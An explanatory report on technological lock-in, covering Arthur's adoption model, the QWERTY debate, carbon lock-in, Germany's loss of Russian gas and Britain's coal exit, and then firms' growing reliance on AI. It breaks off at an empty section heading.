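# Carbon lock-in and dependence on AI: how hard it becomes to give up an entrenched technology

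## What does it mean to be locked in to a technology?

People are locked in to a technology when they keep using it because giving it up would be too difficult or expensive, even though they would not choose it if they were starting afresh. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain how a market can settle on one technology and stay there, and energy researchers later applied it to fossil fuels under the name carbon lock-in. The idea may also apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Firms, governments, armed forces and individuals are giving AI systems work that humans used to do, and it is unclear how hard it would be to take that work back.

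Path dependence means that earlier choices, even accidental ones, make later choices easier or harder. Nearly everything that lasts is path dependent in this broad sense, since every generation inherits machinery, laws and a language that it did not pick. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, usually explained by increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

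Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, explains four sources of increasing returns distinguished by W. Brian Arthur, the economist whose models most later writers on the subject start from. The first is scale, because a producer spreads fixed costs over more units and each unit gets cheaper. The second is learning, because makers and users gain skill and improve the design. The third is expectations, because buyers and makers become surer as adoption grows that the technology works and will last, so they commit to it more readily. The fourth is network effects, where each user gains from other users and compatible equipment, as a driver gains from filling stations. Unruh draws performance against adoption as an S-shaped curve, with increasing returns in the lower half and diminishing returns as the market fills up. Some technologies reach diminishing returns early. Hydroelectric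 power, an example from Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gets more expensive as its use grows because good dam sites run out.

### How chance can pick the winner

Arthur's 1983 working paper contained a small model that reached a wide audience through Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers come to the market one at a time, each when an old machine gives out. They cannot wait. They take whichever technology pays them more at that moment, and they keep it. Half the buyers lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. Some invented numbers show how the model runs:

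| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who lean to A | 10 + 0.2 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.2 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Buyers who lean to B | 8 + 0.2 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.2 for each earlier adopter of B |

If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* have adopted B, a buyer who leans to A will choose B when 10 + 0.2*a* is less than 8 + 0.2*b*, which happens when B leads by more than 10 adopters (*b* − *a* > 10). For example, if 20 people have chosen A and 31 have chosen B, A offers 10 + 4 = 14 and B offers 8 + 6.2 = 14.2, so the buyer chooses B despite leaning to A. Every later buyer also chooses B, because those who lean to B have no reason to leave it and each new adopter adds another 0.2 to its advantage. If A gets 11 ahead instead, every later buyer chooses A.

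Before that point buyers follow their tastes, and the gap between A and B moves up or down by one with equal probability. (At a gap of exactly 10 the payoffs tie, and we assume the buyer still follows taste.) Mathematicians call this a random walk with absorbing barriers, and it eventually reaches one of the barriers with probability one. With these numbers it takes 121 buyers on average. Both technologies start with an even chance, but a run of luck that puts A five ahead raises its chance to 16 in 22, or about 73%, even though A itself has not improved.

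Intervening late also costs more than intervening early. When A locks in, with 31 adopters against 20 for B, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.2 would bring back the buyers who lean towards B. After another hundred buyers, all of whom choose A, the subsidy would have to exceed 20.2.

Arthur concluded that in markets of this kind, the outcome may be inefficient, small taxes or subsidies cannot shift it once it is locked in, an observer who knows everyone's tastes and payoffs still cannot predict it, and the effects of minor early events do not average out. Under diminishing returns, by contrast, each adopter makes the leading technology a little less attractive, so later buyers turn to the other one and the shares end up near half and half whatever order buyers arrive in. A and B are equally good in the invented numbers, so those cannot show inefficiency, but another of Arthur's examples does.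 In it, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster as more people adopt it. Every buyer in turn picks A because it offers the higher payoff at the time, and a large population ends up worse off than it would have been with B.

Two features of the model limit its conclusions. If the gains from adoption level off, for instance because there is little left to learn, both technologies may survive side by side. Nobody in the model ever leaves a technology, so it explains why newcomers all end up adopting the same one but omits the cost of switching.

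### The typewriter keyboard

That cost is central to the best-known historical case, the QWERTY keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes. Remington, the firearms maker that took on the machine in 1873, finished the layout. Among other changes, its mechanics moved the R to the top row so that a salesman could quickly type "TYPE WRITER" using only that row.

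QWERTY's dominance was not inevitable. David estimates that not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs had no arms to jam, and some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Touch typing arrived late in the decade, and its inventors had adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. David identifies three conditions that then entrenched the layout. First, the keyboard had to match the one the typist had memorized, which he calls technical interrelatedness. Second, as more offices owned QWERTY machines, more typists learned QWERTY, which led more offices to buy the machines and lowered the cost of the whole system. Third, the investment was hard to undo because typists could not be retrained cheaply, even though manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply. Between 1895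 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. By then, the layout persisted almost entirely because of typists' skills rather than the hardware.

David thought the market had standardised on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a different one in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which the faster typing it allowed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. He argues that employers still did not retrain their typists because a typist can take the skill to another employer, so no single firm wants to pay for it. The ten-day figure weakens this explanation, because an employer who recovers the whole cost that quickly has little reason to worry about a typist leaving after a year.

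### When is lock-in a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general objection: a path can be expensive to leave without anyone having made an error in taking it or making one by staying. A firm is right to keep an old machine as long as its running costs are lower than the full cost of a new one. To show an error, one has to point to a better path that was available and that somebody knew or could have known about.

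Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret a choice, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble. In third-degree path dependence, a worse option prevails even though a better one was feasible and the knowledge to choose it existed. They accept that the first two degrees are everywhere but doubt that the third is common.

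Liebowitz and Margolis reason that people can make money by correcting a known mistake. In Arthur's example, technology B pays less than A at first but more once enough people have adopted it. If all buyers know the payoffs and expect a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A is unlucky but unavoidable. The error is remediable only if someone knows that B is better and still fails to profit by organising the move. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this by treating A and B as two towns that grow more productive as firms cluster in them. With 100 firms expected, a single landowner in town A could profitably spend at most 1,450 on attracting them, and one in town B up to 2,090, so the owner of the better site can outbid the other. If bringing everyone together costs more than the move would yield, that expense counts like any other, and the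 better alternative was never really available.

Liebowitz and Margolis's own test case was home video, where an early lead did not decide which format won. In their account, Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, then lost its lead to the rival VHS format within months of RCA's launch of a four-hour VHS machine in 1977. The two formats were technically close, but the larger VHS cassette always held more tape, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games. Earlier writers on lock-in had often said that Betamax was the better format and lost by bad luck.

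The case of the keyboard is less clear. Liebowitz and Margolis regard David's version as highly problematic, and Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that the QWERTY family of keyboards were highly efficient adaptations to the needs of their users and the machines of their day. Dvorak's patent is a problem for both sides. Because he owned the supposedly better technology, he had every reason to subsidise its first users, yet few people adopted it in forty years. Either his keyboard was less superior than he believed, or ownership is a weaker remedy than Liebowitz and Margolis suppose.

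David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that inefficiency had never been his main concern. He defines a process as path dependent if its own history shapes the range of outcomes it can finally settle into, whether or not those outcomes are good. He leaves the question of how much of the economy works this way to empirical research. This definition puts the two sides closer than their tone suggests. It also means that lock-in can matter even when a society was right to adopt a technology, because circumstances may change and the society may then find that it cannot give the technology up.

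### Why politics is especially prone to it

The market remedies rely on an owner who gains by moving everyone to something better, and public institutions seldom have one. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that self-reinforcing processes should therefore be common in politics, and he gives four reasons. Political results depend on what many people do together, so one person who changes course alone achieves little. Politics has many formal institutions, which resist change, often by design. People in authority can rewrite the rules in their own favour, which enlarges an initial advantage. Finally, political aims and results are so ambiguous that people may not recognise that they are on a bad path.

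Pierson uses the term path dependence only for processes in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely, so that leaving the path gets harder over time. He illustrates the role of timing with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw changes the chance of red from a half to either one third or two thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Unlike Arthur's market, the urn need not end up all one colour, but the early draws determine the proportions it settles into.

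### Two different losses

When someone says that a firm "cannot afford" to give up AI, they may mean that it would lose the gains AI brought (forgone benefit) or that it would end up worse off than if it had never adopted AI (excess exit cost). Suppose a firm's annual output is 100 before it adopts AI, 130 with it, and 85 in the period just after losing it. Output has fallen by 45, of which 30 is forgone benefit and 15 is excess exit cost. The excess may arise because the firm let experienced staff go, the remaining staff are out of practice, or nobody kept the old procedures up to date. Excess exit cost is this report's own term, not an established measure in economics.

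Separating forgone benefit from excess exit cost matters because every useful technology has a forgone benefit, even those that people can easily drop. A firm that fell back to exactly 100 would be poorer than its rivals, but it would not be trapped. The excess exit cost turns dependence into lock-in as defined at the start. Suppose AI develops a drawback, such as a legal risk or a run of costly errors, that costs the firm 35 a year, so that it nets 95 with AI. A firm choosing afresh would stay out, since it would earn 100 without AI. The firm that already uses AI would keep it, because giving it up would leave the firm with 85. The firm is locked in for any drawback between 30 and 45, a range whose width equals the excess exit cost of 15.

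In practice the baseline is harder to determine than the example suggests. If the firm would have grown to 105 without AI, the excess exit cost would be 20 and the forgone benefit 25. The loss also changes over time. If output climbs steadily from 85 back to 100 over two years, the excess exit cost totals 15, and a patient firm may decide to accept it. The size of the loss depends heavily on the notice period, the time between the decision to withdraw a technology and its removal. A firm that loses its system overnight has to manage with the people it has, without the time to hire and retrain that a year's notice would give it.

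### Giving up a supplier, a model or AI itself

How hard it is to give up a technology depends as much on what a firm gives up as on how fast. Suppose an insurer uses an AI model to draft letters to claimants. It can change supplier by signing a new contract, connecting its software to another company's service and checking that the letters still come out right. It can also give up one particular model, perhaps because of a fault, and move to another, which the same supplier may well offer. Either change involves a switching cost, the cost of moving from one supplier or model to another of the same kind, and an AI system still writes the letters.

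Withdrawal means that the insurer stops using AI for the task. The cost of writing the letters then depends on its fallback capacity, meaning the people, procedures, records and equipment with which it can still do the work without AI. The keyboard debate was about switching, from QWERTY to Dvorak, rather than withdrawal. An office that had to give up typewriters altogether would have needed clerks who could copy letters by hand, and it could not have estimated the cost of that change from the Navy's finding that retraining on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

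Arthur's model also covers only the choice between A and B, with no option to return to the outdated technology that both replaced. Withdrawal can therefore still be expensive when switching is cheap. Cheap switching may even make withdrawal more expensive, because a firm that can change supplier within a week has less reason to keep its own staff practised in the work. If the firm in the earlier example had a switching cost of only 2 for replacing its AI supplier, its excess exit cost would still be 15.

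## What keeps economies tied to fossil fuels, and what has leaving them cost?

A power company that gives up coal needs another way to make electricity, and many other people have arranged their work, savings and homes around coal. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) puts fossil fuels' share of the world's energy at roughly 80%, decades after scientists began to warn about the climate.

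### How institutions grow up around a technology

Unruh attributes this persistence to a "techno-institutional complex", a large technological system together with the public and private bodies that govern its use. His main example is the car. In the late nineteenth century, steam, electric and petrol vehicles competed to replace the horse. Petrol looked the least promising in 1885 because the engines were noisy, dirty and dangerous. But the fuel was very cheap, as a by-product of kerosene refining, and a few historical accidents helped, including the closing of the horse troughs where steam cars got their water.

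A version of a technology becomes the dominant design when it captures enough of the market to be the standard. Engineers then stop comparing designs and work on refining that one, and most manufacturers disappear. About 1,900 American firms built petrol vehicles in the 1890s, a few dozen survived into the 1920s, and by 1955 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had 90% of the home market. The survivors organised themselves around the dominant design. General Motors, for example, split engine development among 22 teams, each responsible for a part such as ignition or lubrication. People in such a firm become very good at improving petrol engines and have little reason to learn about anything else.

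Other industries then invest alongside the carmakers. Cars need rubber, glass, asphalt, refineries and service stations, all of which are worth more when more people drive. Someone who wants to sell a different kind of vehicle has to persuade many suppliers to invest at the same time, and each would rather wait for the others. Established firms also have easier access to finance. American companies paid for nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 out of their own earnings, which newcomers lacked. Banks prefer borrowers with collateral and a record of repayment, so a newcomer often has to rely on venture capital or government research money, on harder terms.

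Automobile clubs and the YMCA set up courses for mechanics, and universities opened departments of highway engineering. Engineers formed a professional society in 1905, and car workers formed a union in 1936. Students trained for the jobs they could see, which kept the car industry supplied with skilled people and left any rival technology short of them.

Governments are usually the last to get involved, and their effect lasts longest. Makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks joined motorists in lobbying for roads. New roads led to more driving, which raised more fuel tax, which paid for more roads. Electricity grew through a similar loop. Regulators approved a power station, the larger system made power cheaper, customers bought more appliances, and regulators approved another station to meet the demand. Officials who back an unfamiliar technology may lose their jobs if the power fails,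 so they tend to approve the familiar one. Many ministries and laws date from this expansion and still support it. Unruh cites an estimate from the late 1990s that governments were subsidising fossil fuels by about 200 billion dollars a year.

The American government sued General Motors for breaking competition law while it kept building roads and protecting oil supplies. It was willing to challenge a dominant firm, but it did not want to weaken the system of cars, roads and oil that the firm belonged to. Such a lawsuit may make it easier for drivers to buy from another carmaker, but it does not help them stop depending on cars.

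Unruh gives a narrative account and does not try to measure how much the lenders, the unions and the ministries each contribute. That makes the theory hard to test, because almost any delay in replacing a technology can be made to fit it. His claim is also more modest than the term "lock-in" suggests. Gas replaced whale oil for lighting and electricity later replaced gas, and he expects the institutions around fossil fuels only to delay their replacement.

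### Equipment, institutions and habits

Seto and colleagues sort the obstacles into three types. One is infrastructural lock-in, which comes from long-lived equipment and the pipelines, refineries and buildings that go with it. WRI's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* gives the example of Ontario, which has contracted and built more than 9,000 megawatts of gas-fired capacity since 2006, much of which should last 30 years. Gas emits less carbon dioxide (CO2) than coal, so emissions can fall at first, but the owners then have an interest in running the plants for their full life. The same worry applies to gas plants built for data centres.

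Institutional lock-in is usually deliberate, and opponents of fossil fuels can create it too, as they did in Germany. Public support for renewable energy began there in the 1970s and grew after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. A feed-in law then guaranteed a market for renewable power, which created firms and investors with a stake in keeping the law. The established power companies lobbied for its repeal but failed. Seto and colleagues report that this failure reassured investors and made renewables grow faster.

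Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and social norms. Someone who drives to work every day stops considering alternatives, so information about buses has little effect. Interrupting the routine seems to work better. In one study, drivers received a free bus pass for a month, and a month after it expired they were still taking the bus more often than before. It is unclear whether such effects last. A review of 77 studies of attempts to change travel habits judged fewer than a fifth to be methodologically strong, and only half of those found that people drove less.

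The three types reinforce one another. Carmakers lobbied for highways, highways made it practical to live in distant suburbs, and people who lived there came to need cars and expect more roads. A city that later wants a tram line has to deal with scattered houses, a transport budget committed to roads and voters who are used to driving. Seto and colleagues say that loosening one type of lock-in hardens the others, but one of their own examples suggests that a change in one area can loosen the rest if a good substitute turns up. When governments negotiated limits on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, manufacturers looked for substitutes and found cheaper ones, and use then fell faster than the treaty required.

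### Does escape need a shock from outside?

Unruh (2002) later argued that an economy is unlikely to escape carbon lock-in through internal development and that outside forces are probably necessary, because the people best placed to change the system benefit from it. SEI's *Breaking the habit of fossil fueled development* lists the 1973 oil embargo, natural disasters and large social movements as examples of such forces.

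Countries can respond differently to the same shock. After the oil crises, France invested heavily in nuclear power, whose share of French electricity rose from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012. Britain went through the same crises, but its nuclear share rose only from 12% to 19% over those years. A shock can even entrench fossil fuels. In *The overlooked role of discourse in breaking carbon lock-in*, Buschmann and Oels describe how a German government extended the lives of its nuclear plants in 2010 and reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, which strengthened coal's position. They conclude that an outside event changes policy only if people come to see it as a reason for change, and that this depends on which arguments were already in circulation.

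The strength of Unruh's claim depends on what counts as outside the complex. If voters, climate scientists and environmental groups all do, then almost every escape has an outside cause and the claim is nearly trivial. If only embargoes, wars and accidents count, the claim is probably too strong. German renewables owed a good deal to laws that built up their own supporters over decades, and no single event forced Britain to give up coal power.

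### How to measure lock-in

*Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson, 2015) proposes four measures for comparing technologies. The first is lifetime, the number of years equipment normally runs. The second is scale, measured by over-committed emissions. If a country is on course to build two identical coal plants a year but its climate target leaves room for only one, it over-commits one plant's lifetime emissions every year. The third is the financial barrier, the carbon price at which it would pay to replace the equipment early with a cleaner alternative. The fourth covers the institutional effects that Unruh described. Erickson has no direct measure of these and uses market share instead. Coal would supply 44% of electricity in 2030 on the high-carbon path and 23% on the low-carbon one, so it scores 44/23, or 1.9.

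The financial barrier is the measure closest to the economics of the previous section. In an invented example, a coal plant produces electricity at a full cost of 70 dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), of which 40 repays construction and 30 covers fuel and other running costs. New wind power costs 45. For simplicity, a MWh of wind is treated here as equally useful as a MWh of coal, although the wind does not always blow.

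| | Coal | New wind | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coal plant exists | 70 | 45 | Wind, by 25 |
| After someone has built it | 30 | 45 | Coal, by 15 |

Before the coal plant is built, wind is the cheaper choice even without a carbon price. Once it is built, the construction cost of 40 dollars per MWh is spent whether or not the plant runs, so the owner compares 45 dollars for wind with 30 dollars for running the plant and keeps burning coal. If the plant emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, a carbon price above about 17 dollars a tonne would cover the 15-dollar difference and close it.

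The excess exit cost here is 40 dollars per MWh. An owner who closes the plant pays 45 for wind and still pays 40 for the abandoned plant, while an owner who never built it pays only the 45 for wind.

Erickson applied the method to the world's energy equipment, using two International Energy Agency scenarios for 2015 to 2030. Coal plants, which last 45 years on average, accounted for 200 of the 270 billion tonnes of over-committed CO2. A carbon price of about 30 dollars a tonne would have been enough to retire a typical coal plant, though Seto and colleagues, describing the same assessment, say that a plant can require up to 100 dollars. Gas plants accounted for another 25 billion tonnes, and retiring them would have taken a carbon price of about 20 dollars. Petrol and diesel cars accounted for 14 billion, and retiring them early would have taken more than 1,000 dollars a tonne.

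It would take a very high carbon price to justify scrapping cars today, even though they wear out much sooner than power stations. The carbon price in this test has to cover the whole cost of the replacement, and a new car is expensive for the amount of CO2 it saves. Replacing cars as they wear out is fairly cheap.

The rankings depend heavily on the scenarios, as Erickson acknowledges. For each technology, the calculation uses the expected cost of the alternative half a lifetime ahead, which for a 40-year coal plant in 2015 meant the cost of wind power in 2035. An error in that forecast changes the carbon price needed to close the plant. In the invented example, if wind costs 57 dollars instead of 45, that carbon price rises from 17 dollars to 30. Market share is also a rough measure of political influence, since a small industry concentrated in a few marginal constituencies may have more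 influence than a large one spread across a country.

### How much has the existing equipment committed?

Researchers have also estimated committed emissions, the total CO2 that existing equipment will emit if its owners keep it for a normal working life. In 2010, Steven Davis and colleagues put the total at 496 billion tonnes (Gt), nearly half of it from power plants. The most detailed update, *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), covers everything in operation at the end of 2018 and puts the total at 658 Gt. In 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gave almost the same figure, 660 Gt, with a range of 460 to 890 Gt.

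| Estimate | Equipment counted | Assumed working life | Future CO2 (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues, 2010 | Power, transport, industry and buildings | Expected life of each type | 496 |
| Later estimate cited by Seto and colleagues | Power plants only | 20 years | 98 |
| | | 40 years | 307 |
| | | 60 years | 578 |
| Tong and colleagues | All sectors, end of 2018 | 40 years for power plants and industrial boilers, 15 for cars | 658 |
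| | The same, plus proposed power plants | The same | 846 |
| IPCC, 2022 | All sectors | Historical patterns of use | 660 |

The word "committed" is too strong for these totals, which are conditional forecasts. The three rows for power plants show how much the totals depend on the assumed working life. Tong and colleagues found that every five years of extra life for power and industrial plants adds about 70 to 100 Gt. Their estimate ranges from 226 to 1,479 Gt, depending on how long equipment is assumed to last and how intensively people use it. Governments can reduce the total by closing plants early, at a cost that depends on the plants' age. The average coal plant was 11 years old in China in 2018 and nearly 40 in the United States. If plants last 40 years, closing the average Chinese plant would give up 29 years of use, compared with almost none for the average American plant.

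These estimates can be compared with how much CO2 people can still emit before warming passes a given temperature. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) puts the remaining amount at 170 Gt for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C, 525 Gt for 1.7 °C and 1,055 Gt for 2 °C. The 658 Gt estimate starts from 2018, so some of that CO2 has already been emitted. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) projected a record 38.1 Gt of fossil emissions for 2025. If emissions had been that high in every year from 2019 to 2025, and had all come from equipment already running in 2018, that equipment would have emitted 267 Gt and would have about 390 Gt left to emit, more than twice the amount remaining for 1.5 °C. This rough calculation leaves out plants built since 2018, which raise the total, and early closures, which lower it.

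Tong and colleagues also asked where early closure would be cheapest. Power and industrial plants accounted for over three quarters of the committed emissions but less than a quarter of the $22 trillion value of all the emitting equipment. Transport accounted for about two thirds of the value and under a tenth of the emissions. This agrees with Erickson's result for cars and suggests that a government short of money should close old power stations first and let cars wear out.

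### Germany loses its Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 shows the cost of giving up a fuel quickly. Russia had supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued over whether to stop buying the gas, and economists estimated what a sudden stop would do to the economy.

Their answers differed widely. Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues, in *What if?* (2022), expected a loss of between 0.5% and 3% of national output. In April 2022 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, warned that an embargo could leave that year's output up to 5% below the bank's earlier projection. Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, put the possible loss as high as 12%. The head of the chemicals company BASF warned that an embargo could destroy the whole economy.

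The disagreement was mainly about how easily users could replace gas. If every user needed gas in a fixed proportion to output, a 30% cut in the gas supply would also cut output by 30%. If users could easily switch to something else, the loss would be close to the value of the missing gas. Gas made up a little over 1% of Germany's total spending, so 30% of it would be less than half a percent of that total. Everyone agreed that the real loss would be somewhere between these figures. Industrialists tended to think of a particular furnace or reactor that could not run without gas, while the more optimistic economists thought of the many ways a whole economy can use less.

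In 2022, Russia itself cut the flow of gas to Europe. Deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline fell to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, and stopped around the end of August. The wholesale price of gas in Europe, which had been about 20 euros per MWh in early 2021, briefly rose above 300.

Germany then had a mild recession. Output grew by between 1% and 2% in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023. Those growth rates understate the damage, which the forecasts measured against how the economy would otherwise have done. In January 2022 the government had expected growth of 3.6% for the year, so the shortfall was around two percentage points. The war also hurt the economy in other ways, but even if gas explained the whole shortfall, the loss in 2022 would fall within the range that Bachmann and Baqaee's group had given and far below the worst predictions.

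Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann reviewed the episode in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany bought more gas from other countries and cut its consumption by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Production fell sharply in the most energy-intensive industries but only slightly in industry as a whole. Some chemical companies made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to produce, and imported it instead. Moll and Schularick had both taken the optimistic side in the 2022 debate they were reviewing, but the figures for gas use and output are public.

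Two things made the actual event milder than the one economists had forecast. They had considered a stop in the spring, but gas kept arriving, at a falling rate, until the end of the summer, which gave Germany time to fill its storage. The winter was also mild. The government spent heavily to limit the damage. It took over the gas importer Uniper and announced up to 200 billion euros to hold down energy bills, though it spent only part of this. Some of the cost may have come later. German industry stayed weak in 2023 and 2024, and economists disagree about how much of that was due to expensive gas.

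In this report's terms, Germany mostly changed supplier. It replaced Russian gas with gas from Norway and elsewhere, and only partly gave up gas itself. Having relied on one pipeline system still made the change more expensive. Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship, because cheap Russian gas had made one seem unnecessary, and it opened its first only in December 2022. It was also able to bring coal plants back from reserve and run its last three nuclear reactors until April 2023, a few months longer than planned, because the old equipment still worked and there were still people who knew how to run it.

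### Britain closes its last coal plant

Britain gave up coal power altogether and took much longer to do so. The world's first public coal-fired power station opened in London in 1882, and Britain's last, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024. Coal had supplied about 40% of the country's electricity as recently as 2012. The government gave plant owners nearly nine years' notice, announcing in November 2015 that it intended to end coal power by 2025 and in 2021 bringing the date forward to October 2024.

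By the time of the announcement, a carbon tax was already pushing coal out. From 2015, British power stations paid £18 per tonne of CO2 on top of the European carbon price. This added about £16 per MWh to the cost of running a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes per MWh, and about £7 for a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes, so coal became about £9 per MWh more expensive relative to gas. Britain already had plenty of gas plants, many of them dating from the 1990s, so power companies could simply run those more and their coal plants less, whereas the owner in the invented example above had to compare an existing coal plant with a new wind farm. Coal's share of electricity fell to about 9% in 2016, and wind power later replaced much of what remained.

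No single figure covers what this cost. Consumers paid the carbon tax through their bills and also paid for the wind subsidies. The closures had no visible effect on national output, and fewer than 200 people still worked at Ratcliffe at the end. The plant dated from the 1960s and had run well beyond the 40 years that Tong and colleagues assume, so its owner gave up little by closing it. An estimate that begins in 2015 leaves out the much heavier losses that coal miners and their towns bore decades earlier, when the pits closed, mostly for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

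Britain also kept a fallback until late in its move away from coal. When gas became scarce in 2022, the government arranged for several coal units to stay on standby through the winter, and the grid operator called on some of them in March 2023. This was possible because the plants were still standing and still had their crews.

### What notice and substitutes did for the cost

Germany had about half a year to prepare and Britain nearly nine years. A simple calculation shows why this difference matters so much for equipment. Suppose a country has equal numbers of power plants of every age from new to 40 years, and each would normally close at 40. If the government bans them without notice, the owners lose all the remaining years of use. If it gives ten years' notice and nobody builds another plant in the meantime, the oldest quarter will have closed anyway by the time the ban begins, and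 the rest will be ten years closer to closing. With N years' notice, the owners lose (1 − N/40)² of the use that remained when the ban was announced.

| Notice | Power plants with a 40-year life | Cars with a 15-year life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5 years | 77% | 44% |
| 10 years | 56% | 11% |
| 20 years | 25% | 0% |

The first years of notice save the most money, especially on equipment that wears out quickly. The price of more than 1,000 dollars a tonne for scrapping cars is therefore not the price of giving up petrol cars. With 15 years' notice, owners would lose nothing on the cars they already had, though they would still pay any extra cost of the new ones.

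Notice has this effect only if people believe it. Owners who expect the government to back down will keep building, which will give them a stronger case for a reprieve when the date arrives. Germany's reversals over nuclear power in 2010 and 2011 gave investors some reason to doubt such dates. Britain's carbon tax helped because it made coal less profitable every year, whether or not owners believed the government would keep to its 2025 date.

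Good substitutes can make up for short notice, up to a point. Germany had only months to replace Russian gas, but Norwegian gas burns in the same boilers, so most users had nothing to rebuild. Losses fell mainly on companies that used a lot of gas and had no cheap replacement for it. Britain had time and spare gas plants, which made its exit from coal easy but left it more reliant on gas. When gas prices soared in 2022, they pushed up electricity prices too, and the British government spent tens of billions of pounds helping people with their energy bills.

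## What ties firms, governments, armed forces and individuals to AI?

Counts of AI users show how many people and firms use AI, but not what would happen if they stopped. Counts of gas customers have the same weakness, because they include both households that rely on a gas boiler in winter and households with electric heating that light a gas fire at Christmas and could manage without it.

### Using AI and depending on it

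The US Census Bureau surveys American employers every two weeks. From November 2025 to October 2026, it asked whether they had used AI in any of their business functions in the previous two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). A florist who had a chatbot write one advertisement would answer yes, and so would a bank that checks every payment with AI.

The share of firms reporting AI use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of U.S. Census Bureau survey results by the consultancy Kent Applied. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was about 41%. In May 2026 the rate was 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

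Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Bureau has changed the question twice. In November 2025 it broadened the question, which had covered only AI used in producing goods or services, and this raised the measured rate from about 10% to about 18%. In October 2026, after a presidential order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering that they did not know then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, as IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

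Other surveys find far more users, largely because they cover different firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) covers small American businesses, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey that Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, ran among graduates of its own training programme. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports October 2026 figures from Ramp, which tracks payments by more than 85,000 American firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper, examines how widely each firm in the Census data uses AI.

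| Source | Share of firms using AI | How far they rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Census data, in Kent Applied and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | 25% | 57% of users have AI in three or fewer business functions |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Executives use it for 1.5 hours a week on average |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 66% | 78% of users say limits on access would slow their growth |
| Goldman Sachs, in The Tribune | 86% | 18% of users have fully integrated it into core operations |
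| Ramp, in Inc. Russia | 57% pay for it | The median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month |

Only the Chamber asked about losing access. Of the AI users it surveyed, 75% said that limits on AI would hurt their profits. These answers are guesses collected by a business lobby, and they mostly concern the benefits firms would lose rather than the extra costs of giving up AI.

Ramp's figures suggest that heavy reliance is concentrated in a few firms. The 1% of firms that spend most on AI had a median monthly bill of $10,200 per employee. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the firms in the sample provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the sample. Many of these customers are technology companies, financial firms and start-ups. Spending is an imperfect measure of reliance, however, because a firm can hand its whole help desk to a cheap model. Customer support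 accounted for 0.8% of AI spending in June and 13.3% in October.

### What makes it expensive for a firm to leave

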